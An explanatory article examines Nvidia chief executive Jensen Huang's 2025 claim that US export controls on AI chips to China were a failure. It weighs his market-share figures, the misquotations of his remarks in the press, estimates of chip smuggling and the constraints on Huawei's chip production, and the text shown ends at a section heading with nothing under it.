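# Jensen Huang's 2025 claim that US chip export controls were "a failure"

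## What Huang said in May 2025 and which controls he meant

On 21 May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told reporters in Taipei that "all in all, the export control was a failure". He was answering questions during Computex, Taiwan's annual computer trade show, and meant the US rules that keep Nvidia's most powerful AI chips out of China. As evidence, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, while AI research in China had continued and Chinese chip companies had sped up. News outlets reported the remark the same day, and several combined it with another remark about a different rule.

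Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls discussed here cover AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers program through its CUDA software platform. The best-known Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend family.

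### The controls up to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Anyone shipping chips above a certain performance to China, or computers containing them, needed a licence, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". To stop China from making the chips itself, the rule also covered chipmaking equipment. The same presumption would apply to licences for American equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that produced advanced logic or memory chips, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

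The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated the official aim in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", for intelligence work and for surveillance. At a briefing six days later, officials described a broader aim. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS linked the controls to keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, a phrase national security adviser Jake Sullivan had used that September.

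Any judgment of the controls depends a good deal on which of these aims is used. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the Chinese military has been denied computing power, but easier to measure a lead in computing, at least roughly. Neither aim includes protecting Nvidia's sales, so lost sales are a cost of the policy and can't by themselves show that it failed.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed some gaps. The original rule had identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS dropped that criterion, kept the performance threshold and added a threshold for "performance density", roughly the performance per unit of chip area. A chip that exceeded either threshold needed a licence. BIS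 also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

To comply with these rules, Nvidia made the H20 for China, a weakened Hopper-generation chip designed to come as close as possible to the American limits. Nvidia sold it for over a year. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told the company that the H20 needed a licence too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. In its filing to the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2025) said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had covered neither, so a chip could comply with them and still move data fast enough to be useful in a very large machine. The requirement also applied to the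 MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Huang calls this measure a ban. It was formally a licence requirement, though Nvidia's H20 shipments to China stopped.

The AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, was separate and dealt mainly with the rest of the world. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and new controls on the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the blocked one, and was partly meant to keep China from getting chips through third countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Bureau of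 Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that the Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May and that a senior Commerce official told staff not to enforce it. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in place, as did the licence requirement for the H20.

### The argument of 21 May

The fullest record of the press session is a partial, lightly edited transcript, Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Huang came to the subject sideways. A reporter had asked about NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia technology for connecting chips, and Huang wandered from there to the H20, the inventory he had to write off, and why China mattered to his company. Someone then asked him, in Mandarin, whether the policy upset him. He said that it didn't, but that he thought the policy was wrong, and he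 gave his evidence in four steps:

1. At the start of the Biden administration Nvidia had "nearly 95%" of the Chinese market, and now it had 50%. Chinese technology made up the rest. Nvidia also had to sell weaker chips there, at lower prices, so it "left a lot of revenue, and nothing changed".
2. AI researchers in China were still doing AI research.
3. When those researchers can't get enough Nvidia chips they use Chinese ones: "They'll use the second best."
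4. Chinese chip companies were talented and determined already, and the controls gave them "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster.

From this he concluded that the control was a failure.

Taken at face value, the share figures show how much of the market Nvidia lost because of the policy, though what exactly they measure is a separate question. Huang's claim that nothing changed does bear on the official aim, but the next steps in his own argument weaken it. If Chinese researchers run short of Nvidia chips and use the second-best chips instead, the controls have made their work harder or more expensive, and an official who wanted a US lead would count that as at least a partial success. The fact that research continued proves little either way, because BIS had never proposed to end AI research in China. The fourth step of his argument is the serious objection.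 If the controls made Chinese chips good and plentiful sooner than they would otherwise have been, whatever the United States gained may not last.

Later in the session, when a reporter asked about Chinese GPU start-ups, Huang returned to the H20 and made a more technical argument. A data centre, unlike a phone, has room for extra chips, so if one chip is too weak, the operator can use two or four. That takes more electricity, but China has cheap power and plenty of land. Huang concluded that Chinese buyers would "just buy more" chips from the start-ups and Huawei, so the ban was "not effective". His argument holds as long as Chinese factories can make enough chips, which he assumed they could and which the 2022 equipment controls were meant to prevent.

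Huang was fairly clearly referring to the whole series of controls on China from October 2022 to April 2025. He spoke of Nvidia's loss of market share over four years, the weaker chips it had to design, and the H20 write-off. Axios understood him that way too, and described the curbs as the ones that began in 2022. He can't have meant the diffusion rule, since no company ever had to comply with it and it could hardly have caused Nvidia to lose half of its Chinese market.

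### The platform argument and the cost of the H20

Huang had explained the thinking behind his complaint two days earlier, on 19 May, in an interview with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. They spoke straight after Huang's keynote speech, and Thompson published the conversation the same day as *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). Huang described AI computing as a platform with a feedback loop. The more of a company's chips are in use (its installed base), the more developers write software for them, which leads to better applications. Better applications sell more chips, which enlarges the installed base again. He called this loop the reason for Nvidia's success.

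On this view, leaving China would do much more harm than a few years of lost revenue. Chinese developers would write for Chinese chips, and their work would strengthen a rival platform that would then spread abroad. Thompson suggested that dropping the diffusion rule had taken Washington halfway to a sensible policy. Huang disagreed, saying that staying out of China was about 90% of the problem, so only 10% of it had been solved.

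Much of the later dispute is about what counts as an American lead. For Huang, it means that the world, including China, builds its AI on American chips. In 2022, BIS meant a lead over China in the technology itself. Selling accelerators to Chinese companies helps the United States keep the first kind of lead but, other things equal, shrinks the second, because it gives those companies more compute (total calculating capacity). People who agree on the facts about the chip market can therefore still disagree about whether the controls failed.

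Part of Huang's platform argument is imprecise because he made two different claims about AI researchers. He told the reporters that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. He told Thompson that half of them "are Chinese", and added that many researchers from China work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Only researchers who work in China would switch to Chinese chips because Nvidia had left.

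Huang was also more cautious with Thompson than he was on 21 May about whether the controls had helped Chinese companies catch up. Thompson asked whether the restrictions had pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open model had impressed the industry that winter, to do better work. Huang said there was "no question we spur them", but also that he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way". If Chinese companies would have caught up anyway, the controls may have been useless, but they didn't contribute much to that progress.

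Huang put the cost of the H20 decision at a $5.5 billion write-off, $15 billion of forgone sales and perhaps $3 billion in lost US taxes. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which he compared to the whole of Boeing. These figures need some care:

- The $5.5 billion came from Nvidia's April filing, where it was an upper limit. The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.
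- Nvidia's quarterly results, Nvidia (2025), put the sales it could not ship in the quarter to 27 April at $2.5 billion, and the expected loss in the following quarter at about $8 billion. That accounts for $10.5 billion of the $15 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that there were later orders which Nvidia would be unable to fill either.
- The $50 billion was a forecast for the whole market, rivals' sales included. On 21 May Huang offered it as a guess for the following year.

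The losses were real, but they fell on a company whose revenue that quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69% in a year.

### "China cannot make AI chips"

On 28 May, a week after Computex, Huang repeated the criticism to Nvidia's investors. In the transcript, Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he says that the United States had based its policy on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips, and that this assumption was "always questionable, and now it's clearly wrong". He argued that China would have AI with or without American chips, and that the open question was whether it would run on American platforms. He also said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad.

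The 2022 rule doesn't appear to assume that China couldn't make advanced chips. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Chinese government was already "developing and producing advanced integrated circuits" for weapons systems, and it restricted chip-making equipment to limit that ability. The bureau would have had little reason to do so if it had thought China couldn't make the chips. Huang has a better point if read less literally, because a ban on selling chips hurts the buyer only while the buyer can't get decent substitutes, so the policy did depend on Chinese production staying limited.

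Huang's criticism on the call applied to a decision by the Trump administration, which had stopped exports of the H20. Fortune (2025) noted that he took care not to provoke the president. On the same call he praised Trump for withdrawing the diffusion rule.

### What several reports got wrong

Huang called the controls "a failure" at a press session on Wednesday 21 May, in an off-the-cuff answer that he introduced with "I think". Some outlets, including The Exchange Asia in *Jensen Huang Slams US Export Controls on AI Chips as 'A Failure'* (2025) and Catenaa in *Nvidia CEO Blasts US Chip Export Controls as 'Failure'* (2025), instead place the line in his keynote, a prepared speech he gave on Monday 19 May.

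The more consequential mistake was to merge two answers. Well after the "failure" remark, a Wall Street Journal reporter asked Huang whether he expected the Trump administration to continue its reversal of the diffusion rule. He said he didn't know what future policy would be, but that the assumptions behind that rule had proved "fundamentally flawed". The main one, he said, was that the United States was the only provider of AI. A Reuters story printed this directly after the "failure" line, as if it were part of the same answer. RTHK ran that version as *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025). A longer version, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), added that his comments were aimed at the diffusion rule. Ma (2025), in *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief*, also merged the two answers, writing for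 the state-owned newspaper China Daily. SiliconANGLE (2025) correctly kept the diffusion rule separate from the H20 ban.

Huang told Thompson that the two policies "go hand in hand", so the merged quotation isn't wildly unfair to his general outlook. But it misleads about the politics, because readers could conclude that Washington had just scrapped the policy Huang called a failure. Washington had scrapped a different policy, and had tightened the controls on China only the month before. The BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'* (2025) invited the same confusion by reporting that the administration was dropping rules "blocking exports to China entirely".

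"Exactly wrong for America", from the Stratechery interview, has a similar problem. Huang said it about the diffusion rule, and in Taipei he also called that rule's aim "exactly the wrong goal". He called the H20 ban "deeply painful" and said anyone who thought it would cut off China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed". GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* misquotes him on the earnings call. It has Huang saying that American policy assumed China could not make "any chips", where Nvidia's transcript has "AI chips". The misquotation attributes to US officials a belief that no one familiar with China's chip industry could have held.

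## What the figures of 95%, 50% and zero measure

In May 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, and in October he said it had fallen to zero. These figures probably aren't a single series, because Nvidia's H20 shipments to China had already stopped when he said 50%. He gave no source for the 95% in the statements below, and he didn't say which products he was counting.

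### How the numbers changed

Huang's 95% figure was for January 2021, when the Biden administration took office. His 50% figure presumably described the market just before the H20 licence requirement of April 2025. In June he told CNN that Nvidia would exclude China from its forecasts from then on (Rogelberg, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*, 2025).

Huang gave the figure of zero on 6 October 2025, at an investor event run by the trading firm Citadel Securities. In the official transcript, Citadel Securities' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang on AI & the Next Frontier of Growth* (2025), he says that Nvidia is "100% out of China" and that it "went from 95% market share to 0%". The remarks did not become public until 16 October, according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025), so press accounts differ on the date. In *Jensen Huang says Nvidia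 went from 95% market share in China*, Ma (2025) placed the interview on a Tuesday, but 6 October was a Monday.

Huang had not defined the market, so journalists did. Caixin wrote about the "artificial intelligence chip market". 3DTested's *Jensen says Nvidia's China AI GPU market share has plummeted* (2025) narrowed this to advanced AI accelerators, but noted that Huang hadn't named any products.

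Huang was even less precise in an interview published on 30 April 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology and national security. *Nvidia Has Zero Market Share In China After Export Controls* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia once had "90-some odd percent of the world's market share" and that in China it had "now dropped to zero". He was comparing Nvidia's earlier share of the world market with its current share of the Chinese market.

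Huang again gave a figure of about 95% for China in June 2026, in the interview on which AP based *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports the remark. This time he said the 95% applied before export controls shut Nvidia out, which could mean before October 2022 or before April 2025. The later date would contradict his figure of 50%.

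The zero is the best supported of the three figures, provided it means Nvidia's own current sales of data-centre accelerators to customers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* pointed out that Huang was talking only about direct sales. Nvidia's annual report for the year to 25 January 2026 fits that reading. Washington licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, which brought Nvidia about $60 million of its $215.9 billion revenue that year. In February 2026 Washington also licensed sales of small numbers of the more powerful H200, but these had produced no revenue by the time of the report. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

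The 95% is harder to check because it is a figure for 2021, and the outside estimates discussed below start in 2024, more than a year after the first controls. Nvidia plausibly had nearly the whole market in 2021, since it still had about two thirds of it in 2024 by one estimate. But the exact number depends on what counts as the market. Nvidia's share would be higher among GPUs alone than among all AI accelerators, which include the chips that Huawei and Baidu design.

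### Outside estimates

The press most often cites two sets of estimates, from IDC and Bernstein. IDC is a market research firm that counts accelerator cards shipped. Bernstein is an equity research and brokerage firm.

| Period | Estimate by | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bernstein | 66% | – |
| 2025 | Bernstein | about 40% | about 40% |
| 2025 | IDC | 55% | 20% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% |
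| 2026 (forecast) | Bernstein | about 8% | about 50% |

The 2025 figures come from an IDC report that Reuters saw and described in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026). IDC counted about 4 million cards, of which Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%) and AMD 160,000 (4%). Huawei shipped 812,000, about half of the Chinese total, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head came next with about 265,000. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

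3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* gives Bernstein's estimate for 2024 and its forecast, and ABC News reports the figures for 2025. Neither article specifies whether Bernstein counts chips or money. A difference in what Bernstein and IDC count may explain why Bernstein's 2025 share for Nvidia is so far below IDC's. If many of the Nvidia cards were cheap, they would raise Nvidia's share of cards much more than its share of spending.

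The forecast of 8% looks far too low by IDC's count. IDC's figures imply that about 2 million cards were shipped in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia. Even if Nvidia shipped no more that year, its competitors would have to ship about 6.5 million cards in the second half to reduce its share to 8%, bringing the year's total to about 8.5 million.

Huang's 50% falls between Bernstein's estimates of 66% for 2024 and 40% for 2025, so it was a reasonable round number for early 2025. His zero is much further from the estimates. Nvidia accounted for more than half of the cards in IDC's count for 2025 and a third of those in the following six months.

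### Zero in October and 55% for the year

Timing explains part of that gap. In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 cards a month. If a company supplies 73 a month from January to September and none after that, it sells 657 of the year's 1,200 cards. Its share is about 55% for the year but zero in October.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, nearly all before the licence requirement took effect. But timing can't explain everything, because IDC's figures imply that Nvidia kept shipping cards afterwards. If 678,000 cards was a fall of 44%, Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. That leaves about a million of its 2025 total for the second half, when it was supposedly shut out.

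Those million cards can't be H20s sold under the August licences. The licences brought in $60 million, which would come to $60 a card. IDC must be counting something else, and there are at least three candidates:

- Server makers may have been shipping machines with chips they had bought from Nvidia months before.
- Nvidia may have sold weaker cards that didn't need a licence.
- Some of the cards may have been restricted chips that reached China through other countries.

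A Chinese account of IDC's 2026 report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), notes that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share by product or say whether it included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. So it isn't possible to tell how much of the 34% was legal trade. The two IDC reports may also define the market slightly differently, which would affect the estimate of a million.

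### Cards, money and compute

A share of cards can also differ a lot from a share of spending or compute. The table below applies invented prices and performance levels to IDC's 2025 card counts, only to illustrate how much these shares can differ. For simplicity, it uses the same values for AMD's cards as for Nvidia's.

| What is counted | Invented assumption | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | None | 55% |
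| Money | An Nvidia card costs twice as much as a Chinese one | 69% |
| Compute | An Nvidia card is three times as powerful | 76% |
| Compute | An Nvidia card is a third as powerful | 30% |

The last row reflects the H20's deliberately limited performance, even though Nvidia makes the world's leading AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* mentions a Huawei accelerator, launched in March 2026, that reportedly has nearly three times the H20's performance. Most Chinese cards shipped in 2025 were weaker than that, so 30% is too low for the real market. Including a restricted Nvidia chip such as the B200 would also raise Nvidia's share. IDC's count can't be converted into compute without a list of models, and compute matters most for the official aim of keeping a lead over China.

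Market share measures how many chips companies buy, but it also matters what they use them for. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese chips had passed half of the market while Nvidia's still dominated the training of the most advanced models. A Chinese company might, for example, run its finished models on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training new ones.

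### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's *Segment Information* reports revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong of $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024, $25.0 billion the following year and $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026. Sales doubled while the 2022 and 2023 controls were in force because the market grew faster than Nvidia's share fell. These customers accounted for about 20%, 19% and 9% of Nvidia's total revenue in the three years.

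These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games, and classify sales by where the customer is based. Nvidia adopted that method during its 2026 fiscal year. It previously used the shipping destination, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, which uses the older figures, lists $17.1 billion for the year to January 2025, about $8 billion less than the new method gives for the same year. It also lists $5.8 billion for the year to January 2023, which can't be compared directly with the newer series.

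The $19.7 billion is surprising for a year in which Huang said Nvidia was entirely out of China. H20 sales account for about $4.7 billion of it. The other $15 billion can include gaming cards and chips that a Chinese server maker bought and delivered to a client in another country, but Nvidia's table doesn't list these separately. Caixin reports that Nvidia's revenue from mainland China and Hong Kong was still $2.77 billion in the quarter to 27 July 2025, down 24.5% from a year earlier, although H20 shipments hadn't resumed. Huang had good reason to complain about losing the data-centre business in China, but Nvidia still had some Chinese customers.

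### Chips already in use

A share of sales also leaves out the chips that buyers already own. IDC's two counts add up to about 6 million cards shipped in China from January 2025 to June 2026. Nvidia made about 2.9 million of them and Huawei about 1.4 million. Counting chips from earlier years would probably raise Nvidia's share of the total further, since its share of sales was higher then.

Huang's own platform argument rests on the installed base. By that measure, Nvidia's share was far from zero in mid-2026, and it was still the largest platform in China. A platform can keep its users for years after sales stop, though Nvidia's position would weaken as its chips aged, and developers who expected no new supply might switch early.

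### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without importing any. A company in Beijing can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. The chips count as a sale to Malaysia, and Nvidia's share in China stays the same. If a Malaysian company owns the data centre, Nvidia's accounts based on customers' headquarters wouldn't show the Chinese user either.

In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also cite reports that operators in Southeast Asia with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. This suggests that the rental business is substantial, though it doesn't show its total size. Rental makes up for some of Nvidia's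 lost sales, but it is also a gap in the controls for officials who want to limit China's compute, and market share figures for China don't show it.

### Smuggled chips

On 17 May 2025, four days before he called the controls a failure, Huang told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", meaning the movement of restricted chips to forbidden buyers through other countries or front companies. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) records his two reasons. He said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one in a backpack, and that customers monitor themselves because they want to keep buying.

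The weight of the machines was a poor argument. To divert servers, a front company can order them openly, have them delivered to a permitted country and send them on as ordinary freight. Smaller servers and single cards are also much easier to move than a two-ton rack. Singapore was already investigating possible violations when Huang spoke.

In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. Huang told the Citadel audience that one of Nvidia's rack-sized systems uses 120,000 watts. Such a rack can hold 72 GPUs, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 12,500 racks, or about 900,000 GPUs. The conversion is rough because the real total would include older models and might include power for cooling. The result is still more than the 812,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in 2025, and Nvidia's restricted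 chips are much stronger than the H20.

Part of their evidence is public trade data. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records as exports to China.

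That gap doesn't prove smuggling, because trade records often disagree and the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which can legally take the same route. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use prices to identify the AI servers. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary ones, and the average rose sharply in 2026. From this they put the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion for the year.

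The price data are fairly strong evidence that AI servers were moving along this route, but weaker evidence of which chips they contained, because customs records don't list the chip model. The 1.5 gigawatt figure can't be derived from public data alone. It relies partly on private sources and on a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check it. The estimates could also be too low. The $11 billion leaves out remote rental, and the authors believe the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

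Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control where its chips go once they are in the supply chain.

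He also told the senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was diverting chips to China. He therefore knew about the investigation when he told Bloomberg in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, though an investigation isn't proof and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025.

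## Whether the controls strengthened Huawei, and whether that makes them a failure

When Huang called the controls a failure, he combined three claims: that they cost Nvidia sales in China, that they made Chinese chips better or more plentiful than they would otherwise have been, and that the policy had therefore failed. Hardly anyone disputes the lost sales. Huawei has also grown, but it might have done so without the controls. Even if the controls caused all of that growth, they would be a failure only if it defeated their purpose.

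### How many chips Huawei makes

In 2025 Nvidia gave the Trump administration a report arguing that it should be free to sell better chips to China. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the document, Nvidia wrote that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of the market. It added that Huawei's stockpile, together with the growing capacity of its Chinese manufacturer SMIC, gave Huawei the flexibility to satisfy demand worldwide. The estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely:

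| Estimate by | What it covers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to Congress in June 2025 | Advanced chips China could make | 200,000 |
| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | Ascend 910Cs, high end of several estimates | 800,000 |
| IDC | Huawei cards shipped in China | 812,000 |
| Nvidia, in its report | AI chips Huawei would sell | 1 million |

For 2024, Nvidia put Huawei's sales at 200,000 to 450,000.

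Lutnick's figure may be compatible with the others, because Huawei could sell more chips than China made. Nvidia's report cited Reuters reporting that Huawei had a stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and illegally diverted to it by Sophgo, a Chinese company. Nvidia's estimate of a million isn't independent evidence either, because the company did no new modelling and took its numbers from think tanks, consultancies and banks. Still, if IDC counted correctly, Nvidia's figure was much closer than Lutnick's to what Huawei sold.

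Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chips and AI policy, thinks the stockpile undermines Nvidia's case. He doubts Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could have had that many chips made in China. Sales of TSMC-made chips show that enforcement failed, but not that the controls created a strong Chinese chip industry.

Nvidia's claim about worldwide demand was far-fetched. McGuire, who helped design the controls as a government official, calculated that 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would have 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 production. He expects the gap to widen even if Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for performance.

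Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor controls who supports them, objects to using the number of chips as a measure of competitiveness. "Having a lot of chips is not a synonym for being competitive," he told The Wire China. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems "is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models that developers had optimised for Chinese hardware. Those models are evidence that Huawei's chips are useful, but they don't show that developers can train leading models without Nvidia, whose chips still dominated that work in July 2026.

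### Performance, memory and yield

Huawei's chips have improved a good deal. The Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, is much faster than the H20. Heim says that it and its successor, the 950DT, still fall short of the H200 because their memory is slower. Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026) lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Nvidia lists the H200, a chip from 2023, with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, reaches 8 terabytes per second.

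A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights over and over as it produces text, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. Fast AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market. The US government restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024.

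HBM now seems to be one of Huawei's tightest constraints. No Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker said the price of a single unit of one advanced type had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, so the exact price is uncertain.

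The shortage has also made finished chips more expensive. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). They said the older 910C had gone from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. HBM is scarce everywhere, so the controls can't be the whole cause. But Chinese companies typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay, and the controls probably explain much of that difference.

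Manufacturing is another limit. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so it prints fine features in repeated passes on older equipment. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the share of Huawei's AI chips that worked had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, which still left more than half of them faulty.

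In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company also admitted supply could not keep up. Huawei seems to be designing chips faster than its suppliers can make them.

Huawei's customers have been short of chips. One of Reuters' sources said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was so short of computing power that the smaller Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned deliveries to 100,000 chips and gave up some it had reserved for itself. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

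Huang had already conceded a shortage of Nvidia chips in his remark about the "second best". These reports also undercut his claim that Chinese buyers could make up for the shortage by buying more of the weaker chips, since in 2026 they often couldn't.

### What the controls added to Beijing's own plans

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within a decade. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019. American measures before 2022 may have strengthened Beijing's ambition. Washington restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020.

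Beijing lacked willing customers for Chinese chips. If Huang's 95% figure is roughly right, Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia chips almost exclusively in 2021, seven years after the fund began. They had little reason to rewrite their software for a weaker chip. Once Washington limited what Nvidia could sell them, they had to try Chinese chips, and their orders gave Huawei revenue and practical experience. This is the most convincing part of Huang's causal argument, and Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers benefited from the gap Nvidia left in the market.

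But Washington also restricted what Huawei needs to make chips. McGuire argues that Nvidia leads Huawei largely because of the controls on chipmaking equipment. Huang objects to the ban on selling finished chips, which increased demand for Huawei's products. The restrictions on equipment, memory and TSMC's services limited Huawei's supply. Huang's argument roughly supports dropping the ban on finished chips while keeping the restrictions on supply, but it doesn't show that the controls as a whole helped Huawei.

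A rough calculation for 2025 gives a sense of the net effect on China's compute:

1. McGuire's 5.3% implies that Nvidia's production was worth about 15 million Ascend 910Cs.
2. Chinese customers' share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19% to 9%. If their share of its computing power also fell by ten points, they lost the equivalent of 1.5 million 910Cs.
3. By IDC's count, all Chinese chipmakers together shipped 1.65 million cards, many of them probably weaker than a 910C.

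On these numbers, the controls would have raised China's computing power only if they were responsible for at least nine tenths of what the Chinese chipmakers shipped. That's hard to believe, given how long Beijing had been funding the industry. But revenue is a crude measure of computing power. The loss was larger if the H20 offered less computing power per dollar than the chips China would otherwise have bought, and smaller to the extent that Chinese companies used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad.

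The calculation covers only one year, and Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can pay for better designs and help its suppliers expand. If Huawei eventually makes as many good chips as China wants, the controls will have delayed China for some years but shut Nvidia out of the Chinese market for much longer.

### What happened when Washington allowed sales again

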